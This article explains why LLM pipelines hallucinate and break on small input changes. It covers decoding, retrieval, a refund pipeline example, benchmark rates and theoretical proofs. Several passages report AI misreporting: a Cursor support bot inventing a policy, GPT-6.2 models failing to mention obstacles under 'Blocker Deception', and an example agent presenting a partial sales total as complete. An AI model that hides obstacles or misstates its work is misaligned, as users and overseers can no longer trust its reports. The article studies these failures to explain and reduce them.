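# Hallucination and fragility in LLM pipelines: causes, evidence and remedies

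## How an LLM pipeline produces an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Many applications call an LLM several times, often with a document search and some ordinary software in between, and use the output of each step as the input to the next. Such an application is called an LLM pipeline, and each step is called a stage.

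Pipelines can produce fluent but false text, which researchers call hallucination. They can also be fragile, meaning that a small change in the wording of a question, the documents or the output of an earlier stage may change the final answer. Both problems arise partly from how a model generates text and how one stage passes text to the next.

Most pipelines in business use have run their stages in a fixed order. Of the 20 systems in the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 followed a workflow their builders had set in advance. One of them always looked up coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then searched for risks. In the paper's survey, 68% of deployed agents (systems in which a model chooses at least some of its own next actions) ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in. Models have improved a good deal since then, so longer and freer runs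 may now be more common.

### From text to a list of probabilities

An LLM works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for the company's Claude models. Software turns the incoming text into a sequence of tokens, and the model does a very large amount of arithmetic on that sequence to produce one score for every token in its vocabulary. A last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

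Training sets the numbers that the arithmetic uses. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, the model processes huge amounts of text, and the training program adjusts it to give more probability to the token that came next. Later phases turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, but each pass through the model still produces a list of probabilities, and a separate step picks a token from it.

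*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) includes part of one such list. The correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. For the first token of the answer, the model gave probabilities of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St", which all begin accepted names. It gave 0.312 to "Mos", which begins a wrong answer.

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, picks the most probable token. Here that is "Mos", which leads to a wrong answer even though about half of the total probability was split among openings of the right one. The other common rule, sampling, draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. It would produce "Mos" about 31% of the time and an opening of the right answer about 50% of the time, so the picking rule alone can determine whether this answer is right. Yeom and colleagues found this kind of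 splitting mostly in small models and in models without instruction training, so the example illustrates the mechanism clearly but is not a typical error of a large current model.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the list of probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, and "Mos" leads "Saint" by 1.28 to 1. The lead grows to 1.64 to 1 at 0.5 and to nearly 12 to 1 at 0.1, and it shrinks to 1.13 to 1 at 2. Temperature zero means the greedy rule. Lowering the temperature makes answers more uniform rather than more accurate, though people sometimes do it in the hope of accuracy. In the cathedral example, it moves the probability of the wrong answer closer to 1.

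Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Developers can no longer control this setting on some models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs them to omit temperature from requests.

### Why an early token matters

Once the software has picked a token, it adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the reply. In mathematical terms, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

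P(reply) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × P(token 3 | context, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The bar means "given". Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already picked, and ordinary generation has no step for erasing a token. A model can generate "that was wrong" and continue differently, but the earlier words stay in the text and keep influencing what follows.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a question about the British head of state. Suppose the model begins its reasoning with "The current year is". The likely answer is Queen Elizabeth if the next token is 2021 and King Charles if it is 2024. To look for such forks, they took finished replies from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. At each position they swapped in other reasonably probable tokens and had the model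 complete the reply many times from there. In one reply, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely outcome until the 34th token, after which nearly every completion gave a different actress, Mia Sara.

Most tokens do not shape the answer in this way. Yeom and colleagues measured a newer model's uncertainty at each token position and found that it was close to zero at most positions and peaked sharply at a few. In one reply, the token chosen at an early peak determined that the answer would concern Britain, and the token chosen at a later peak determined the name. The tokens in between mostly served grammatical functions.

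Early mistakes can sharply reduce a model's accuracy, but later ones can do more damage. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) examined reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. A wrong first step lowered final accuracy sharply, although the models sometimes changed course with a word such as "Alternatively". *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) planted wrong numbers in the worked solutions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that late errors were more damaging. On school mathematics problems, an error at the second of four steps cut accuracy by about 15%, while an error at the last step cut it by about 52%. The two results are compatible because an early error influences more of the text but also leaves more room for correction, while a wrong number in the last step affects the answer almost directly.

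### What enters the context

The context is all the text that a model receives for one call. It usually opens with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message, the conversation history and any documents that a search has retrieved. It may also include tool results, such as a record from an order database, and the outputs of earlier stages. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens.

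The user's own words may be a small part of the model's input, as Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out. The parts can also conflict. When Anthropic staff read records of their own use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, they found single requests that contained both an instruction to leave documentation "as appropriate" and an instruction not to add comments.

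A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Unless the application puts a fact into the context again, the model has only the general knowledge it learned in training. Space is less of a constraint than it was. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million characters. Builders still pass on much less than they could, because long contexts cost money and models use them less precisely. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes systems in which a helper model works through tens of thousands of tokens and returns a summary of one or two thousand, so the next call has the summary but not the material it was based on.

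### A refund question in four stages

For example, an online shop might answer customers with a four-stage pipeline. A customer writes, "My headphones came last week but I don't want the order any more. Can I get my money back?"

The shop has two policies that might apply. Under the returns policy, a customer may send back delivered goods within 30 days for a full refund. Under the cancellation policy, a customer may cancel an order for a refund only before it leaves the warehouse. This customer has the headphones and is well within the 30 days, so the right answer is yes.

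| Stage | What it receives | What it does not receive | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewrite (LLM) | The customer's message, the conversation history, an instruction to write a search query | Any policy text | A short query |
| 2. Retrieve (search program) | The query | The customer's message | The best-matching policy |
| 3. Draft (LLM) | The customer's message, the retrieved policy, instructions for the reply | Every other policy | A draft reply |
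| 4. Check (LLM) | The draft, rules on tone and format | The customer's message, all policy text | The final reply |

Stage 1 exists because user queries are short and ambiguous, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes, and often not phrased like the policy documents that answer them. Stages 2 and 3 together are a simple case of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching for documents and placing them in the context before the model answers.

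Suppose stage 1 produces the query "refund policy for returned order". The search program in stage 2 converts the query and each policy into lists of numbers, scores how close each policy's list is to the query's, and passes on the policy with the highest score. If the returns policy scores 0.82 and the cancellation policy 0.79, stage 3 receives the returns policy and drafts a reply telling the customer to send the headphones back for a full refund. The reply passes stage 4's checks for friendly tone and correct format, and the pipeline sends it.

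Stage 1 might instead produce "refund policy for cancelled order", which differs by one word and is an understandable reading of a customer who no longer wants an order. The scores then shift slightly, to 0.78 for returns and 0.83 for cancellation, and stage 2 passes on the cancellation policy. Stage 3 applies a rule that allows refunds only before dispatch to a customer whose headphones have already arrived. It drafts: "Thank you for getting in touch. We can refund a cancelled order only until it leaves our warehouse. Yours has already arrived, so we cannot offer a refund." The draft is polite and correctly laid out, and stage 4 has no policy text to compare it with, so it approves the draft and the customer is refused a refund they were owed.

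The scores moved by a few hundredths, but stage 2 keeps only the top-scoring text, so stage 3 received a completely different one. Greedy decoding has the same property, since a slight shift in probability can put a different token on top. Stage 3 worked correctly, since its draft follows from the policy it received. A strong model might detect that a cancellation rule fits delivered goods badly and run a second search if the pipeline allowed it, but this pipeline only runs forward. The model could still mention returns from general knowledge, but any terms it gave for this shop would be guesses.

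Changes of this size can worsen real searches. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, had a small model, Ministral 8B, rewrite 648 questions about personal finance. One user had asked about a way to "transfer" stock into a retirement account. The model replaced "transfer" with "rollover", but the document with the answer used only "transfer". The search score fell from 1 (the relevant document ranked first) to 0 (it was missing from the first ten results). Overall, rewriting made the results worse for 225 questions, better for 122 and no different for 301.

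Rewriting queries can still help in some collections. Kotte found that it improved 30 of 50 queries in a collection of research on COVID-19 and harmed 16. One gain came from replacing "2019-nCOV", an early name for the virus, with the term that most of the papers use. Nearly all of the rewrites, helpful or not, replaced some words, and the result depended on whether the new words were closer to those in the documents or further from them.

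The variation can also start with the customer's wording. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested systems in which the model decides whether to search. Rewording a question without changing its meaning flipped that decision in up to 55% of cases. Such a change may not reach the final answer. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, found that some later stages damped earlier changes, while others magnified them.

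### Whether an answer is right, and whether it stays right

A tester who ran the refund pipeline once, and happened to get the query with "returned", would record a correct answer and have no sign that the next customer with the same problem might be refused. Checking whether the answer stays correct when the inputs vary slightly takes more than one run.

Average accuracy also does not show whether a pipeline fails on particular questions or on particular wordings. Suppose two pipelines each get 80% of refund questions right across many wordings. The first answers 80 questions in 100 correctly however the customer phrases them and always fails on the other 20, so the shop can find those 20 and send them to a person. The second answers every question correctly in four wordings out of five, so no customer can be sure of a correct answer and the shop has no fixed set of bad questions to send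 to a person.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure reliability separately from accuracy. They consider a system unfit for real users if it handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", whatever its average score. Across 15 models, they found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose, though these models predate the current generation.

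A stable pipeline can still be wrong every time. If the refund pipeline always retrieved the cancellation policy, it would turn down every customer in this position, however they worded their message. Some small changes in the input should also change the result. "Returned" and "cancelled" mean different things, so the search program was right to fetch different policies for them. The fault was in stage 1, which could turn the same message into either word, so a test of stage 2 alone would have found nothing wrong. Finding the failure requires varying the customer's wording while keeping their situation fixed, then comparing the final replies.

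## What counts as a hallucination

People could reasonably disagree about whether the refund pipeline's wrongful refusal was a hallucination, since the drafting model made nothing up. "Hallucination" covers two faults, and a reply can have either without the other.

In the broad sense, a hallucination is any statement a model presents as fact that is false or that the supplied sources do not support. This includes factual errors, which are false whatever the sources contain, and unfaithful outputs, which the sources do not support even if they are true. It excludes fiction and guesses labeled as such.

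The shop's replies could fall into any of four groups:

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied sources support it | From the returns policy: "You can send the headphones back within 30 days." No fault. | From the cancellation policy alone: "We cannot offer you a refund." Factual error. |
| The supplied sources do not support it | "The money will reach you in five working days." The shop does pay that fast, but the retrieved policy has nothing on timing. Unfaithful output. | "We will deduct a 10% restocking fee." The shop has no such fee. Both faults. |

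A stage that compares the draft with the retrieved policy can catch the restocking fee, but it will also flag the harmless line about five working days. It will miss the wrongful refusal, which only someone with the shop's other policies can detect.

Faithfulness also depends on which text the judge compares the answer with. The refusal is faithful to the one policy the drafting stage received, but it conflicts with the returns policy in the shop's files. A tester should use the retrieved text to judge the drafting stage and the whole collection to judge the pipeline. When a model answers from memory, with no sources supplied, the tester can check only for factual errors.

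### Two support bots that gave out false policies

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes how Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. It linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada would not pay.

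Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site. The tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission" and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees.

The chatbot's reply contained a factual error. Whether it was also unfaithful is unknown, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The chatbot may have returned a prewritten answer that was wrong or out of date, a search stage may have fetched an old policy, or a language model may have made up the 90-day rule with the correct page in its context. The exchange took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes a prewritten answer more plausible but does not prove it.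 An airline representative later admitted to "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, which is consistent with all three explanations. Writers who cite the case as an LLM hallucination are therefore making a claim their source does not support.

In 2025, an AI support bot at Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, told users about a login policy that did not exist. Some users had asked why the editor logged them out when they switched devices. The bot replied under the name "Sam", and Fortune reported that it described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new policy. One email called "one device per subscription" a core security feature, according to eWeek. Some users threatened to cancel before Michael Truell, a co-founder, corrected the claim on Reddit. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*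 reports that Truell attributed the incident to AI hallucination and a bug in session management, the software that keeps users logged in.

The email described a policy that did not exist, so no genuine policy document can have supported it. But calling the error an "AI hallucination" does not identify the stage that failed. The bot may have had no documents, or its search may have returned a passage about subscriptions that the model turned into a rule. Or a customer may have asked whether a new policy was behind the logouts, and the model may have said yes. Each of these faults needs a different repair, but a final check of every policy in the draft against a list of real ones could have stopped the email in all three cases.

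### Lying, bad reasoning, agreement and omission

A hallucination can also be a lie or a reasoning mistake. Calling a statement a hallucination means that it is false or unsupported, while words such as "lie" and "reasoning mistake" describe how the statement came about.

To lie is to state something one believes to be false in order to mislead. A lie and an honest error can be the same sentence, so telling them apart takes evidence beyond the wording of the reply, such as the model's reasoning. If the drafting model had received the returns policy, worked out in its reasoning that the customer qualified, and then refused the refund anyway, that would point towards deception, and a better search stage would not fix it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) separates the two in its testing, under the headings "Hallucinations" and "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users".

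A reasoning mistake starts from correct material and reaches a wrong conclusion. Suppose the headphones arrived on June 3, the customer writes on June 28, and the model counts 35 days instead of 25. The resulting refusal is wrong and the policy does not support it, so it counts as a hallucination in the broad sense. Because the model already had every fact it needed, a date calculator would help but more documents would not.

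People make such mistakes too, and the Air Canada decision contains two. The tribunal lists the fares that Moffatt paid as $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but it calculates the damages from a total of $1,630.36. It makes another $10 error in adding up what the outward flight should have cost. Together, the errors made Moffatt's damages $20 too low.

When a model agrees with a user's false belief, researchers call it sycophancy. For example, a customer might write, "I know you allow 60 days for returns," and the model might wrongly confirm it. Asking the same question without the false belief helps to identify the cause. If the model no longer says 60 days, it was probably following the customer. An automated check can miss this error if it treats the whole context as evidence, because the context includes the customer's message, which supports "60 days". Anyone testing for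 faithfulness therefore has to specify which parts of the context count as sources.

Omission is different because the answer may contain no false statement. If the return period ends tonight, "You can send the headphones back for a full refund" is true and the policy supports it, but it leaves out the deadline, and a customer who waits until the weekend will lose the refund.

### Cases at the edge of the definitions

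Whether it is a fault to add a true statement that isn't in the source depends on the task. Someone chatting about headphones may welcome facts from the model's general knowledge, but readers of a contract summary will assume that everything in it comes from the contract. The line about five working days should be judged like the contract summary. It happened to be true, but the customer could not trace it to anything, and the model could have produced "two working days" in the same way.

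A model can also faithfully repeat an error in its source. A summary of the Air Canada decision that gave Moffatt's total spending as $1,630.36 would match the decision and be wrong. This is a hallucination by the broad definition, though many people would not call it one, since the tribunal made the mistake. "Factual error inherited from the source" is a clumsier label but more useful, because it makes it clear that the document needs correcting. A more careful model might add up the fares and give $1,640.36. Because that figure appears nowhere in the decision, a crude checker that searched the source for each number would flag the correct total and accept the tribunal's.

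The definitions can miss lucky guesses. Suppose the shop uses four couriers equally often, and a customer asks which one has their parcel. A model that has no tracking record and simply names a courier will be right about a quarter of the time. If the question came with no sources, the correct guesses are neither false nor unfaithful, so they do not count as hallucinations, even though the model produced them in the same way as the wrong ones. Accuracy tests mark them correct. If the pipeline had supplied an order record that did not name a courier, a check against that record would catch both the right and the wrong guesses. This is one reason to test whether answers are supported as well as whether they are true.

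The hardest case is an agent that does not mention a problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

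Suppose an agent has to total a year's sales from 12 monthly files, but the December file is missing. If it reports "Sales for the year were $1.1 million", it has made a factual error. If it makes up a December figure, the output is unfaithful and almost certainly false as well. But it might report only "I added up the monthly sales files, and the total is $1.1 million". That is literally true of the 11 files it found and would pass a check against them. The manager will still read the figure as the full-year total, and any later stage that receives the report without the agent's log will use it as such.

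This last report is an omission, not a hallucination. Whether it is also deception depends on what the model had detected. Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) refers to "known obstacles", which rules out an agent that never detected the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and the company's October card lists that heading separately from "Hallucinations". "Deception" may be too strong for some of these cases, since a model that shortens a long record has to leave something out. Testers can detect the omission, even if the motive is unclear, by comparing the final report with the log of what the agent tried and what failed.

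### Why published rates disagree

Published hallucination rates for models range from about 3% to over 80%. Some of the spread comes from real differences between models, but much of it comes from what publishers counted as a hallucination and the total they divided by.

One widely cited figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as follows:

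hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 50 correctly, answers 43 wrongly and declines 7. Its hallucination rate is 43 out of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly, or 86%. In the same results, 43% of all the questions got a wrong answer, and 46% of the answers the model attempted were wrong.

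Two more invented models show how far the measures can diverge:

| Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 | 7 | 86% | 43% | 46% |
| 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 9% | 47% |

The model with 90 right answers has the worst AA-Omniscience rate of the three, and the model with 10 right answers has the best, though both give 9 wrong answers per 100 questions. The rate is a sensible measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of holding back when it lacks the right one, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will receive a false answer. A model can also lower its rate by being vague, because partial answers count in the denominator but not the numerator.

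Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly at the same setting. It therefore gets about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% or so are partial or declined. Its hallucination rate should be about 57%, since it gives wrong answers to about 12 of the 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly. The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

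The most accurate model's rate is about 14 times that of the two Gemini models. The Gemini models give fewer wrong answers, at most 4 per 100 questions, but they must also give fewer right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three net scores at different settings, the lowest of them 64, so a model with a 4% rate cannot be answering much more than two thirds of the questions correctly. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, at 8%. Its name indicates 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards, so its rate is probably low because it declines to answer most of the questions it does not know.

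Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which is easy to misread as 4.2% of all questions. The rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Voss also placed the model among those that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. If so, the rate applies to at most 55% of questions, and wrong answers make up at most 2.3% of the total.

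The same conversion makes the older results less startling. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it answered about 22% wrongly. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku and more than twice as many wrong ones. At that time, only three leading models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

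Models have improved greatly since then. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's results, the top accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, so the current 79% comes from a harder test. Removing easy questions has little effect on the hallucination rate. If the model with 50 right, 43 wrong and 7 declined loses 20 questions that it answered correctly, its rate stays at 86%, while its wrong answers rise from 43% to 54% of all questions.

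Summarization tests measure unfaithful output, meaning statements in a model's summary that the source text does not support. A true addition counts as a fault, but a falsehood copied from the text does not. Voss cites rates of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash from a leaderboard that the company Vectara maintains. These figures do not contradict an AA-Omniscience rate of 81%, because the models were given the information they needed and the denominator was different. Summarization tests usually report the share of summaries that contain at least one unsupported statement. If 100 summaries have ten sentences each, and seven of the summaries contain one unsupported sentence each, the rate is 7% by summary and 0.7% by sentence.

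Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination" in two senses. In AA-Omniscience, it means a wrong answer from memory. In Artificial Analysis's 120-task version of a legal test by the company Harvey, judges compare each piece of work with the documents supplied for the task. Work that meets every other requirement earns nothing if it contains a "material hallucination", which means a departure from those documents that is serious enough to matter.

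Some published hallucination rates come with too little detail to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details about the evaluation" behind OpenAI's internal hallucination figures, not even the number of test items. That number matters because a 5% rate is much less certain when it comes from 100 items than from 10,000. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11% with 100 items, but only from 4.6% to 5.4% with 10,000.

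## Why language models state things they do not know

Language models often state a specific falsehood when they lack a fact, even though they could decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

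They argue that pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible details. Later training could remove this habit, they say, but most of the tests developers use to compare models reward it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument and added experiments.

### Generating is at least as hard as judging

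The argument about pretraining starts from the task of judging whether a finished statement is valid, which looks easier than writing one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model that rarely generates errors could also judge validity well. So where nobody could judge validity well, a well-calibrated model must generate errors.

The proof covers a finite set of plausible texts. Some are valid (the set V) and the others contain errors (the set E). The sizes of these sets are |V| and |E|. The model learns only from valid texts, an assumption that favors it because real training data contain mistakes. After pretraining, the model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E, which is the chance that a text it generates contains an error.

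Now imagine a test of judgment. Half of its items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the source, and half are errors, each equally likely. A simple rule turns the model into a judge: accept an item if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. If m is the share of items that the rule gets wrong, then:

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts that the rule accepts and the share of the source that those texts make up.

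The factor of 2 arises in both of the ways the rule can fail. If the rule accepts an error, that error made up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the rule rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the source, they make up 5% of the test, and a calibrated model must give about 10% of its own probability to rejected texts. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each rejected text has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to errors.

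For a single unknown birthday, one date is valid and 364 are wrong. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so m is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

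Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model can learn to distinguish a correct spelling from a misspelling it has never seen, so m is small and the formula allows a low error rate.

Pretraining also tends to keep the calibration error δ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling it would improve the model's predictions, and training pushes towards such improvements. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training.

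### Facts that appear only once

The number of such gaps in a model depends on its training data, and Kalai and colleagues estimate it from facts that appear exactly once. Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The share of statements that appear once, which they call the singleton rate, is then 20%.

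A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of statements that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample is missing. If that share is 20%, then about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about people who are not in the sample. A calibrated model will produce statements about such people equally often, and it can get their birthdays right only by luck. The model could memorize the birthdays of the people mentioned once, but their number indicates how many other people it has no information about.

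Kalai and colleagues summarize the result as a hallucination rate of at least 20% on birthdays for a model fresh from pretraining. The full theorem subtracts three terms from the singleton rate:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements, and the inequality holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million statements and δ = 0, the minimum is about 18%. With 1 million, it falls below 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no useful minimum. The third term accounts for chance variation in small samples, so the simple version of the rule applies only to very large training sets.

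Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models simple enough to control completely, which predict each item in a list from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 movie records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied the share of records that appeared only once (the singleton rate). As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate can stay below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

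Miao and Kearns then deliberately made their models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40%. They also fine-tuned language models on short biographies, and the repetition significantly reduced hallucination in six of the eight configurations they tested. These results support the view that both the singleton rate and δ affect hallucination, though the models were far smaller than commercial ones. Running the same check on a leading model would require access to all its training data.

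Other hallucinations have little to do with rare facts. Books and articles usually appear in many places, including library catalogs, reading lists and other works, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Models have also miscounted letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

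### Is hallucination inevitable?

The formula holds for any model, but it does not imply that a model that can abstain must make errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about birthdays makes no errors. If the source always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the source. δ is then 1, which cancels out the rest of the formula, so the minimum error rate is zero.

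So a model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration in the theorem's sense, a match between the model's output and the text it learned from. It can still be calibrated in the more familiar sense, with stated confidence that matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

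Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not solve the problem. If half the answers to birthday questions in the training data are "I don't know", a calibrated model will give that answer about half the time too. When it gives a date for someone it has no information about, the date will almost always be wrong.

Giving up calibration is also not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone cannot prevent this. But they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen. Their result therefore applies to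 arbitrary facts, not to everything new that a model might produce.

Other proofs use the theory of computation. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the correct output for every input. It proves that no model can learn all such functions, so every model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong.

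Proofs of this kind typically use a diagonal argument, which starts with a numbered list of all possible models and a numbered list of questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something model 1 does not output, the correct answer to question 2 as something model 2 does not output, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one answer wrong.

Such a proof shows that errors exist but not how often they occur. Even infinitely many errors can be a vanishing share of all answers. A model that erred on its 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th answers, and so on forever, would make only seven errors in its first million answers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this point in the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and their subtitle adds that "innate" inevitability cannot explain the problems people meet in practice. Panigrahi, Wei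 and Zhang (2026) study the rate itself in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. In their mathematical model, some tasks are impossible if the generator must eventually stop making errors, but possible if it can keep making them at a rate that approaches zero.

The two sides also define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the correct one, including "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The second definition is more useful to someone running a refund pipeline, because it distinguishes wrongly refusing a refund from passing the customer to a person.

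*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the computability proof to argue for adding document search and human review. Both may help, but the proof is a weak reason to add search. A model combined with a search program and a fixed set of documents is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument applies to it too.

### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

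If models can avoid errors by abstaining, developers could train them to do so more often. They may not, because tests that count only correct answers reward guessing. Such a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 30% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, its accuracy is 60%. If it guesses, it can expect 12 more right answers and 28 wrong ones, which raises its expected accuracy to 72%. A developer choosing between two versions of the model by accuracy would pick the one that guesses.

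Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little credit, but under its scoring instructions an admission of ignorance could still rank below a fair answer that contained factual errors.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is:

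c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. The model should therefore answer only when c is greater than t.

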